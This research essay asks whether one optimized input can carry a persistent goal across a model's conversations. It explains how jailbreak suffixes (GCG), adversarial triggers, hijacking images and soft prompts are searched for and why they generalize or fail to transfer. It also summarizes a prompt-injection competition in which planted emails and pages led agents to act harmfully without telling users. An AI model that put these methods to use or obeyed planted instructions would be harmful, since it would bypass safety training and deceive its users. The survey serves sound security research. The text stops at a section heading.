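# Can a single optimized input carry a persistent goal across many conversations?

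## What would it mean for one input to carry a goal?

A universal trigger is a short text, or an image, that has the same effect on a language model whatever else the model receives with it. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) searched for a trigger that would make a program that judges the tone of reviews misread favourable reviews as hostile. Attaching a trigger of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced the share of favourable reviews the program labelled correctly from 89.2% to 0.4%.

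The same kind of search also works on models that hold conversations and operate other software, where a fixed input might do more than cause a wrong label. It might change the model's behaviour many turns later, or in conversations that begin after the input has gone. It might also change what the model works towards, as well as what it says next. Judging such claims takes some knowledge of how a model processes text, and a definition of "goal" strict enough to rule some things out.

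### How a model processes a conversation

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the steps in a single run. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents it. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers for every token. These intermediate numbers are called activations.

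Attention is the operation through which one token's activations come to depend on those of other tokens. An earlier draft of the textbook, from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives a simplified version in which the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over that position and everything before it:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and the coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ grows with the similarity between $x_i$ and $x_j$. The coefficients are all positive, though often tiny, so a string near the start of a text has some influence on every token after it.

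Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern these computations. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, so a conversation changes only the activations. Whatever the model picked up from a prompt is gone when the conversation ends, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and the next conversation has to supply it again.

Within one conversation, the accumulated text serves as memory. A model's context window is all the text it can draw on while producing a response. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the limit is up to a million tokens, and each new turn contains the whole earlier conversation, including images. Something a user pasted in at the first turn is therefore still part of the input at the fortieth, unless the software has dropped the oldest turns or replaced them with a summary.

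Chat products arrange this text with a chat template, a set of marker tokens that separate the operator's words from the user's and the model's. The operator's part, the system prompt, comes first and sets the model's role and tone. Users usually don't see it, and it can be thousands of tokens long.

Refusals have a different origin. Developers train the model on examples of polite refusals to harmful requests, and then on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer and lowering that of the worse one. The worse answer becomes unlikely, but the model can still produce it, and an input that shifts the probabilities back can elicit it.

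### Four kinds of artifact

An optimized artifact is one thing that someone finds by search or training and then reuses unchanged. There are four kinds, and they enter the model at different points.

- A text trigger enters as ordinary tokens. Wallace and colleagues set out the method in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019): start with a string of some chosen length, then replace its tokens again and again, using gradients (estimates of how a small change would affect the error) to pick the candidates worth trying.
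- An optimized image enters through the part of the model that converts pictures into vectors, which then sit in the sequence beside the vectors for words. Pixel values can change by very small amounts, so the alteration may be invisible to a person.
- A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors that takes the place of embeddings at the front of the input. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, compare such vectors to "virtual tokens". They need not match any real word, which gives the search more room than it has with text. Li and Liang's own version, the prefix, goes further and sets the activations at every layer for those positions.
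- A steering vector bypasses the input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, describe the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result. Steering adds one more term. If $x^l$ is the total at layer $l$, the software replaces it with $x^l + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the fixed vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

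A steering vector is not strictly an input, but it belongs with the others because it raises the same question of whether one fixed thing, computed in advance, can carry a goal across conversations that nobody foresaw.

The practical difference is who can deliver each kind of input. Anyone who can type to a chatbot can deliver a text trigger, and anyone who can put a picture where people will download it can deliver an image. Wallace and colleagues assumed full access to the model's internals when searching for triggers, but delivering one doesn't require that access. Soft prompts and steering vectors require control of the software that runs the model, so only the developer, the hosting company and, for models with published weights, anyone who has downloaded a copy can use them.

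### What the search selects for

A later paper with a similar name, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), writes the search for a text trigger as a single formula. With $a$ standing for an artifact of any kind, it reads:

$$a^{*} = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\, L\big(f(x; a),\, \hat{y}\big)$$

$D$ is a collection of prompts and $x$ is one of them. $f(x; a)$ is the model's response to that prompt when the artifact is present, $\hat{y}$ is the response the searcher is after, and the loss $L$ measures the distance between the two. The search averages the loss over many prompts and keeps the artifact with the lowest average. (Many steering vectors come from a shorter calculation, the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, but they too summarize many examples in one fixed object.)

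A trigger can fail on some prompts even when average accuracy is low, so "universal" is always a matter of degree. In the review experiment, the model still labelled 2.4% of favourable reviews correctly with a five-token trigger and 0.4% with a ten-token trigger.

The target matters more for the question of goals. In the formula, $\hat{y}$ is the same for every prompt, so the search selects for one fixed output, and any more flexible behaviour that results is a by-product. The target can also vary with the prompt, as when Li and Liang trained prefixes to turn tables of data into sentences and each table had its own correct description. Searching for a goal would take a different loss, one that scored the outcome of a whole conversation regardless of the words that led to it.

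Success on the prompts used in the search proves little, since the artifact may exploit their peculiarities, so researchers measure the effect on held-out prompts, which played no part in making it. The strength of this test depends on how far the held-out prompts differ from the originals, which is worth checking in every study. One of Li and Liang's datasets drew its training tables from nine subject categories, and half of its test covered five categories absent from training. A good score on those five is stronger evidence that the effect generalizes than a good score on new tables from the original nine.

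### How far an effect can reach

Held-out prompts measure reach across prompts. Reach across turns means that the artifact still affects the model's answers after the conversation has moved on from the point where it was introduced. For instance, the altered image in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) leaves the model's answers normal until the user raises a chosen topic. Reach across models means that an artifact made on one model works on another. Subhash and colleagues found that a trigger Wallace's group had optimized for OpenAI's GPT-2 produced the same kind of offensive text from Meta's OPT-350M. None of these implies the others. A trigger might work on every opening question but lose its effect by the third reply, or last through a long conversation on one model but have no effect on its successor.

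Two different things can look like reach across conversations. In one, the artifact is re-applied in each conversation. For example, the operator of a shop's chatbot might put a trigger into the system prompt. Every customer would then see the altered behaviour, perhaps for months, but nothing would pass from one conversation to the next. The software would insert the string each time, and deleting that one line would end the effect.

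An effect is carried when the model itself stores or passes on something that reproduces the effect. Many models now work as agents that call other programs, and they may be able to write notes that later conversations load. For example, a trigger might lead a model to write a note favouring one phone. If the model reads that note in a conversation the next week, without the trigger, and recommends the phone, the effect has been carried. An experimenter can test for this by removing the trigger, opening a new conversation and supplying only what the model wrote.

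When an artifact is re-applied in each conversation, the persistence comes from whoever keeps inserting it, and a thousand affected conversations show only that the artifact works across many prompts. A carried effect can continue after the original artifact is gone, so a defender has to find and clean whatever the model left behind. What remains may also contain less than the original, as when a note preserves a recommendation but loses everything that produced it.

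### From a fixed output to a goal

Reach is how far a change extends, regardless of what has changed. For example, someone might make an artifact for a chatbot that helps people choose a phone, hoping to sell one particular phone model.

At the simplest level, the artifact produces a fixed output. When asked about phones, the chatbot recommends the same handset in the same words to every customer, even one who has just returned that handset. The image attack mentioned above is designed to produce this kind of output, in its case a prescribed message.

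An artifact may instead release a behaviour that training had suppressed. Suppose the chatbot normally refuses to write fake customer reviews but agrees when the artifact is present. If asked, it will then write them as readily for a rival's phone as for the maker's, because the artifact has only removed the refusal and the user still supplies the purpose.

Changing a trait or persona, a stable pattern of character and manner, goes deeper in one respect because it affects answers to every kind of request. If the chatbot becomes a pushy salesman, it flatters people, hurries them and talks up whatever is under discussion. It promotes the phone only when the phone is the subject.

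Pursuing a goal would look different from all of these, because the test for a goal is whether behaviour changes with circumstances so that the outcome stays the same. The chatbot would ask one customer about photography and dwell on the camera, and it would show another, who is short of money, how to pay in instalments. If it could operate the shop's ordering system, it would offer to place the order. With a customer who is tired of sales talk, it would say very little. These words and actions have almost nothing in common except that each makes the same purchase more likely.

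These levels do not rank artifacts by danger. Releasing a suppressed behaviour could do far more harm than a persistent wish to sell phones.

The test has a history in the philosophy of biology. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) takes two marks of a goal-directed system from Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, as a homing torpedo does after passing whales draw it off course. Plasticity is the tendency to find a way to the goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea treat both as matters of degree and count movement towards the goal only where it exceeds chance. The phone example needs the same correction, because a chatbot will sometimes recommend a popular phone even without the optimized input.

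An old objection to marks of this kind is that a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from wherever it is released, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel answered that a goal-directed system must have internal parts that adjust to one another. An artifact that raised the probability of the phone's name in every context would resemble the bowl, because the conversation would keep returning to the phone however often the user changed the subject. That return is therefore weak evidence of a goal. A better test would use a case where the habitual response spoils the outcome. Suppose a customer says they distrust chatbots and will buy whatever this one criticizes. A model with only a habit of promoting the phone would still praise it and lose the sale.

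Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a trial of roughly this form, with a goal stated in the prompt and no artifact. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Most of the behaviour followed the goal, but some of it looks like a habit of collecting keys, which only the version without the door could reveal.

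Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a chatbot that loses the awkward customer may lack the goal, or may have it and sell badly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separate the two by testing how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal, and they find that most models don't use them fully. An artifact should not face a stricter standard than a plain instruction, so the fair comparison is with the same model when the system prompt tells it to sell the phone. Good behaviour can also mislead. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with a bad goal may behave well while that is useful to it, so they propose examining activations as well as actions.

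Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measurement can be objective. A mouse running towards cheese may want this piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger, and the same run fits every description. The chatbot's goal might likewise be to sell this phone, any phone of this brand, or whatever the shop has overstocked. In their view, a high score shows only that a formal model of goals fits the system well. This is a strong objection to any claim to have found the one goal inside a model. It is a weaker objection to a comparison in which the experimenter names the outcome beforehand, varies the obstacles, and counts how often the outcome occurs with and without the artifact. Putting another phone of the same brand on the shelf would narrow the possible descriptions further, but more than one would always remain.

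## How can one input change answers to prompts it was never tuned on?

Researchers first found universal artifacts for programs that label photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that, laid over almost any photograph, would make the program mislabel it. If $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label for photograph $x$, they wanted a pattern $v$, small enough that people would hardly notice it, such that

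$$\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x) \quad \text{for most } x$$

Their method takes the photographs one at a time, skipping any whose label the current pattern already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest further change that would change the label, adds it to the pattern, and trims the pattern if it exceeds the size limit. After several passes through 10,000 photographs, one pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks the researchers attacked.

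A random pattern of equal strength changed about 10% of labels. The difference comes from the geometry of the network. Each photograph has a direction in which the smallest change leads to a wrong label. If those directions had nothing in common, a shared pattern would need to be at least ten times as strong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions for many photographs and found that most were combinations of relatively few basic patterns. Even a random mixture of the leading 100 changed the labels of 38% of new photographs. So a network's weak points are largely the same from one input to the next, and a search needs few examples to find them. A search using only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the thousand categories, produced a pattern that changed the labels of over 30% of new ones.

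### From pixels to tokens

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can't become slightly different. The search in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* gets round this by working with embeddings. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token now at position $i$ of the trigger, and $e'$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by roughly

$$L(e') - L(e_i) \approx (e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

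The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} L$ measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each number of the embedding. A quick multiplication with this gradient scores every token in the vocabulary. The scores are crude because the gradient is only accurate for small changes, and swapping a token changes the embedding a lot. The search therefore uses them only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on the shortlisted tokens and keeps those that lower the loss most.

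Some of the weaknesses this search finds come from the training data. Wallace and colleagues attacked a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When the second sentence did follow from the first, adding one common word to its start made the program label the pair a contradiction 99.43% of the time. That word appeared mostly in contradictions in the training data, so the program had learned to treat it as a sign of one.

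A second experiment used a program that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. The trigger contained the answer the researchers wanted, and the search optimized the tokens around it. When they later replaced that answer but kept the surrounding tokens, success on "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 44.5%. Those tokens evidently led the program to treat whatever stood between them as the answer to a "why" question.

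Chat models gave the search a new target, the trained refusal. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for a suffix, a string that goes after a harmful request and makes the model comply. They did not specify the whole answer. Their loss was the negative log probability of an agreeable opening that repeats the request:

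$$L = -\log p(\text{agreeable opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

A model that begins by agreeing tends to continue, so the suffix only needs to be optimized to make the model open with a few words of agreement. The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), considers swaps at every position of the suffix at each step, whereas an earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance. When the task was to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded for 88% of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 25%.

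Zou and colleagues made a universal suffix by optimizing one string over 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. So the suffix releases a suppressed behaviour and does not add a new goal.

### Why many prompts make a more general artifact

When the loss sums over many prompts, so does the gradient. A token that helps on most of the prompts lowers the sum much more than one that exploits the wording of a single prompt, so the search keeps the more general token. Zou and colleagues also found that it works better to start with one request and add another only after the suffix succeeds on all the current ones.

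Research on universal goal hijacking provides a clean measurement of the effect. The name is misleading here, because the "goal" is just to make the model output one particular sentence, such as a fake security warning, whatever the user asked. In *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested each suffix on 1,000 everyday prompts and counted an attack as successful only if the model's response matched the sentence exactly.

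Suffixes tuned on a single prompt worked on an average of 0.6% of the test prompts. A suffix tuned on 50 rewordings of one request for health advice worked on 5%. A suffix tuned for the same target sentence on 50 prompts chosen to differ as much as possible in meaning worked on 92.6%, and the average over ten target sentences was about 91%. Both sets had 50 prompts, so the gain came from the variety of the prompts.

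But ordinary variety seems to be enough. When Huang and colleagues picked 50 prompts at random from a pool of 1,000, the suffixes averaged 84%, and even the 50 most similar prompts in the pool gave 83%. Sets of 10, 20, 30 and 40 prompts gave 46%, 87%, 76% and 78%. These uneven results suggest that any single run depends a good deal on luck, and the comparisons used only one target sentence.

A plain request worked far less often than an optimized suffix. Telling the model to ignore the user and print the fraudulent warning worked on 6.3% of prompts, and asking for a harmless sentence about water worked on only 39.9%. All the models ran with a system prompt that asked for safe answers, which may explain part of the difference between these two rates. The optimized suffix scored high, but it still produces a fixed output, so a question about boiling water and a request for a poem get the same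 warning.

### Images that work on unseen questions

Unlike text, an image can be changed in small steps during the search. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) worked with LLaVA, an open model that takes a picture and text together. They adjusted the pixels of one picture until the model behaved as they wanted across about 52,000 ordinary instructions, then tested the picture on 1,000 instructions held out from the search. When each pixel could change by up to an eighth of its range, the picture made the model print a chosen sentence in answer to all 1,000. The best text suffix they found, which took up as many token positions as the picture, succeeded on 13.5%. Most of the suffix's failures contained the right sentence followed by stray tokens, so the strict scoring exaggerates the difference.

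Another picture made the model copy the user's message into a command for sending email. It succeeded on 96% of the held-out instructions under the same pixel limit. Because the output changes with the message, one fixed input can evidently impose a rule and not just a fixed sentence, though this rule is about as simple as a rule can be.

The most flexible result came from a method that Bailey and colleagues call Prompt Matching. They took a text $p$, which stated that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome, and looked for a picture $\hat{x}$ that would have the same effect as the text. If $M$ is the model, $I$ an ordinary picture and $c$ an instruction from the user, the search aims for

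$$M(\hat{x},\, c) \approx M(I,\; p + c) \quad \text{for all } c$$

The instructions had almost nothing to do with Paris or Rome. For a question about the capital of the United States, adding $p$ wouldn't change the words of the answer, but it would slightly shift the token probabilities, and the search matched those probabilities.

With no limit on how far the pixels could move, the model's answers to 85% of 20 test questions were consistent with Rome when it was shown the finished picture, compared with 100% for the text itself and 0% for an untouched picture. Asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber, which $p$ did not mention, so it had worked out a consequence of the false premise supplied by the picture. But the share of answers consistent with Rome fell to 40% when pixels could move by at most an eighth of their range, and to 5% when they could move by at most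 about 3%, a limit at which the fixed sentence still appeared 99% of the time.

Believing that the tower is in Rome doesn't give the model a goal, because that premise doesn't commit it to bringing anything about. The same method could in principle train a picture to imitate a text that states a goal, but Bailey and colleagues tried only the false fact. Such a picture would at best make the model pursue the goal as strongly as the written instruction does, because it is trained only to reproduce the instruction's effect.

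### What the strongest suffixes do inside the model

Some suffixes generalize even though they were optimized on only one prompt, so variety among the training prompts can't be the whole explanation. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, each optimized on a single harmful instruction. They paired every suffix with 741 harmful instructions and used a classifier to grade the responses. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

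The 1,200 suffixes are not all independent, because they come from 300 runs of the search and include intermediate versions. A suffix near the bottom of the range, at 2% of the 741 instructions, works on only about 15. Those might all closely resemble the instruction it was tuned on, since most of the instructions come from AdvBench, a collection assembled by Zou and colleagues in which 25 entries contain the word "bomb". A suffix that works on half the list clearly also works on instructions that are less similar.

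These single-instruction suffixes did much better than the 0.6% that Huang and colleagues measured, probably because the targets differ. A suffix that targets a prescribed sentence has to make the model output that sentence instead of what the user asked for. The model can already comply with any request, so a suffix that targets compliance only has to make it more likely to do so.

To find where this happens, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked parts of the model's attention. The harmful instruction comes first in these prompts, followed by the suffix, a few marker tokens from the chat template, and then the response. Information can pass between positions only through attention, so setting the attention between two stretches of text to zero shows whether the attack depends on that connection. Across 1,000 successful attacks, cutting the link from the suffix to the template markers made almost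 all of them fail, while cutting the link from the suffix to the response did so only occasionally.

The suffix does more than get the model to begin its response with "sure". The researchers tested this by writing an agreeable opening into the response themselves and cutting the link again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of attacks in which both had the same instruction but only one had succeeded. When they copied the attention output at the template markers from the successful run into the failed one, the model complied in most cases. The few tokens just before the response therefore carry most of the attack's effect, which fits other evidence that safety training acts mainly on the opening of a reply.

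The next step was to measure how much of the activity at that point comes from the suffix. Let $j$ be the last template marker, and let $Y_{i \to j}$ be the vector that token $i$ contributes to it through attention in a given layer. The sum of these vectors over all tokens is the total attention output, $Y_j$. The dominance score of a stretch of text $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T} Y_{i \to j},\; Y_j \right\rangle}{\lVert Y_j \rVert^2}$$

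The angle brackets mean a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. All the tokens' scores add up to 1, so we can read $D_T$ roughly as the share of the output that $T$ accounts for.

GCG suffixes scored over one and a half times as high as other endings of similar length, such as random words, requests about style, and handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly all of the output and the harmful instruction for almost none. This suggests that one suffix can work for many requests because the request has little influence on how the model begins its response. Later tokens can attend to the request directly, which is presumably how the model still answers it.

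If this account is right, suffixes that capture more of the output should work on more instructions. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between this dominance and the number of instructions a suffix worked on was 0.55 in layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), one of the layers where the link was strongest. A smaller test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model, found a correlation of 0.62. The relationship held even when the researchers calculated dominance only from attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. However, these correlations leave much of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

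Interventions provide stronger evidence than the correlation does. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to the search that rewards attention from the template markers to the suffix. With this term, the average share of instructions on which suffixes tuned on a single instruction worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. They also scaled down the strongest 1% of attention links between the user's text and the template markers while the model ran. On a test set built so that 60% of attacks succeeded, this reduced the success rate to 9% on Gemma2, 24% on Llama 3.1 and 16% on Qwen2.5, while scores on general ability tests dropped by about two points at most. The experiment didn't include attacks redesigned to get past this defence, so the figures may overstate how well the defence works.

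Subhash and colleagues had earlier proposed a different explanation, that a trigger behaves like a point in the model's space of meanings, near the texts it was tuned to produce. When they compressed GPT-2's internal representations into a few dimensions, a trigger for offensive text landed among offensive sentences. But triggers tuned to argue against vaccination and for a flat Earth landed near sentences on both sides of those questions, and the model's output also took both sides. A trigger's position in that space seems to determine the output's topic more reliably than its stance.

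They had also looked for unusual attention to trigger tokens in DistilBERT, the model they used to classify reviews, and found no conclusive sign of it. This is limited evidence against attention capture because DistilBERT has no chat template and no refusal to overcome, and because raw attention weights are a different quantity from the contributions that the dominance score measures. The two explanations may be compatible, since the dominance score measures how much a suffix contributes and the geometric account concerns what it contributes. Ben-Tov and colleagues largely left the direction of the captured output for later work, and their results cover one family of attacks on fairly small models.

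### From one model to another

Early results encouraged the idea that an artifact general enough to work on any prompt would also work on any model. The pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made on one network, VGG-19, changed 78% of that network's labels and between 54% and 74% of labels on five others. The trigger that made GPT-2 produce racist text led to explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples from the original model and 58% from a version three times the size.

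Zou and colleagues then reported that suffixes made only on open models also worked on commercial ones. They tuned the suffixes on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of chat models built on Meta's LLaMA, and tried them on 388 harmful requests. Their best-known figures count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, but only the figures for individual suffixes show what a single input can do.

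| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues suggested that the score on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. This makes Vicuna partly a copy of the model under attack, and attacks are known to transfer easily between a model and its copies.

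Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They used more varied requests, judged answers with a trained classifier instead of searching for refusal phrases, and counted only the increase in harmful answers over the same requests without a suffix. Suffixes tuned on Vicuna often worked on Guanaco or MPT-7B-Chat, but sometimes failed on other models. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, three of the models whose makers had trained them for safety with comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes didn't transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat in either direction.

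These transfer tests kept the requests used in the search and changed only the model, which was enough to end the effect. When Meade and colleagues instead kept the same model and changed the requests, most suffixes tuned on models with lighter safety training generalized across five collections of harmful instructions.

Their results partly agree with the earlier ones, since they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. A suffix that works on every model may still exist, because they ran the search only three times for each set of source models and results varied greatly between runs. Some of the suffixes that failed to transfer were also weak on the model they were tuned on. Those tuned on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points.

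The image hijacks are a clearer example, because they were close to perfect on the original model. Pictures that made LLaVA print the chosen sentence never did so on another model, BLIP-2, and pictures made on BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues then trained one picture on LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, together. On held-out instructions, it worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but still 0% on BLIP-2. It made the chosen sentence somewhat more probable on BLIP-2, but not enough for the sentence to appear. The test for the 2016 patterns was much easier, since any wrong label counted as a success.

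An optimized input may work on new prompts but fail on new models because the search formula averages over prompts while the model, $f$, stays the same. A new prompt is another sample of what the search has already averaged over, and the same weights process it. A new model replaces $f$, and the loss doesn't measure how another model would respond. The weaknesses the search exploits, such as a few shared directions in a network or a string that draws attention to itself, depend on particular weights. Another model may share these weaknesses if it was trained on similar data or derived from the same earlier model.

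Continuing to optimize an input on its source models can make it transfer less well to others. Zou and colleagues found that a suffix's success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though its loss on the source models was still decreasing slightly. Wallace and colleagues found something similar in 2019. Deleting tokens from a trigger always weakened it on the model it was made for but could strengthen it on another, in one case from 49.7% to 72.9%.

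Averaging over several models helps, but a narrow sample of models is limiting, just as a narrow sample of prompts is. Huang and colleagues got 5% with fifty rewordings of one prompt, and a handful of chat models descended from LLaMA is a similarly narrow sample.

Texts that people write may transfer better between models, because they work through meaning, which models trained on similar text share. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, a public competition with 464 participants. They planted instructions in emails, files and web pages that AI agents would read during a task, and tried to make the agents do something harmful, usually without telling the user. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, and 8,648 succeeded.

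Among the successful texts, Dziemian and colleagues found a cluster of 63 that were nearly identical. All came from one participant and told the agent that it was inside a simulation. Together, they worked on 21 of the competition's 41 behaviours and on 9 models. The participant could adjust the details from one text to the next, so any single text may have worked on fewer behaviours and models.

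The organizers also ran 2,679 successful attacks, unchanged, on every model. How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first succeeded against. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack that gets past the strongest training probably exploits a weakness most models share, while one that works on an easier target may exploit a weakness few others have. But 44 is a small sample, and participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which would make the attacks look more transferable than they are. Many attacks also failed when the organizers reran them on the model they had originally worked on, so some of the failures on other models may be due to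 chance.

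## What can a soft prompt do, and what limits a fixed prefix?

Every trigger in those transfer tests was made of real tokens, whether a search or a person found it. A soft prompt's vectors don't have to match real tokens, so a trainer can adjust them directly.

In prompt tuning, the trainer puts a few such vectors in front of the embeddings of the user's text. The trainer runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which shows how to change each number in the vectors to make the desired answers more likely. The trainer then adjusts the vectors slightly and repeats, leaving the model's weights frozen. Prefix tuning trains vectors this way at every layer. When Li and Liang used it to make GPT-2 describe tables, they needed to store only about 250,000 numbers per task, roughly 0.1% of the model's size.

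*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classes prefixes as extensions of a network rather than changes to its weights. Removing the prefix restores the original model exactly. A soft prompt therefore affects a new conversation only if the software applies it again.

A soft prompt doesn't have to match tokens in the vocabulary, so the optimizer can adjust it in small steps, as it can with an image, and has more inputs to choose from. Any text prompt can be expressed as a soft prompt made of its tokens' embeddings, but most soft prompts have no equivalent text. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, measured the difference on Meta's LLaMA-7B. Prompting the model with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn produced 24,426 different completions. Varying a single trained vector produced 46,812 different ten-token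 outputs in a non-exhaustive search.

### How a prefix and a conversation share attention

The limits of a prefix follow from the arithmetic of attention. A layer contains several attention heads, each of which performs its own attention operation. For the token it is processing, a head gives every visible position a score, and each position contributes a vector called its value. Let the content (the ordinary text of the conversation) have scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, and let the prefix have scores $r_k$ and values $u_k$. The head takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so its output is

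$$o = \frac{\sum_k e^{r_k} u_k + \sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{P + C}, \qquad P = \sum_k e^{r_k}, \quad C = \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Multiplying and dividing the prefix part by $P$, and the content part by $C$, gives the form that He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived:

$$o = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{C} \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{\sum_k e^{r_k} u_k}{P}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{P}{P+C}$$

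The first fraction is what the head would compute without the prefix, and the second is attention over the prefix alone. Here $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Every token added to the conversation increases $C$ and decreases $\lambda$.

Suppose a prefix has 20 vectors and each scores 2 above every content token. Only differences between scores matter, so the content scores can all be 0. Then $P = 20e^2 \approx 148$, $C$ is just the number of content tokens $n$, and

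$$\lambda = \frac{20e^2}{20e^2 + n}$$

With 100 content tokens, $\lambda$ is about 0.60 and the prefix dominates the head's output. $\lambda$ falls to 0.13 with 1,000 tokens and 0.015 with 10,000.

Real attention heads don't give all content tokens the same score, and a single highly relevant word can take most of the attention in a short text. Training can also raise the prefix's scores. Because attention weights grow exponentially with score, a prefix score 6.6 above the content's would be enough to restore a share of 0.60 at 10,000 tokens. A small share also doesn't always mean a small effect, since the prefix's values may be large and later layers may amplify them.

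The calculation also treats one token in isolation. A token near the start of a conversation has little content before it, so the prefix gets a large share of its attention, and later tokens can then attend to that token's altered activations. The model's early replies, written under the prefix's influence, also stay in the context as ordinary text. The prefix's effect could therefore persist after its direct share of attention has shrunk, so its decay over many turns has to be measured rather than calculated from the formula.

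Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, blame this competition for prefix tuning's poor results on newer models. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on one example per category and tested it on new examples. With prefix tuning, it sorted encyclopedia abstracts into topics with 61.3% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. On questions about dates, the scores were 21.3% and 67.4%. These figures fit the explanation but don't isolate competition as the cause, because the comparison varies the training method, not the input length.

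### What a prefix leaves unchanged

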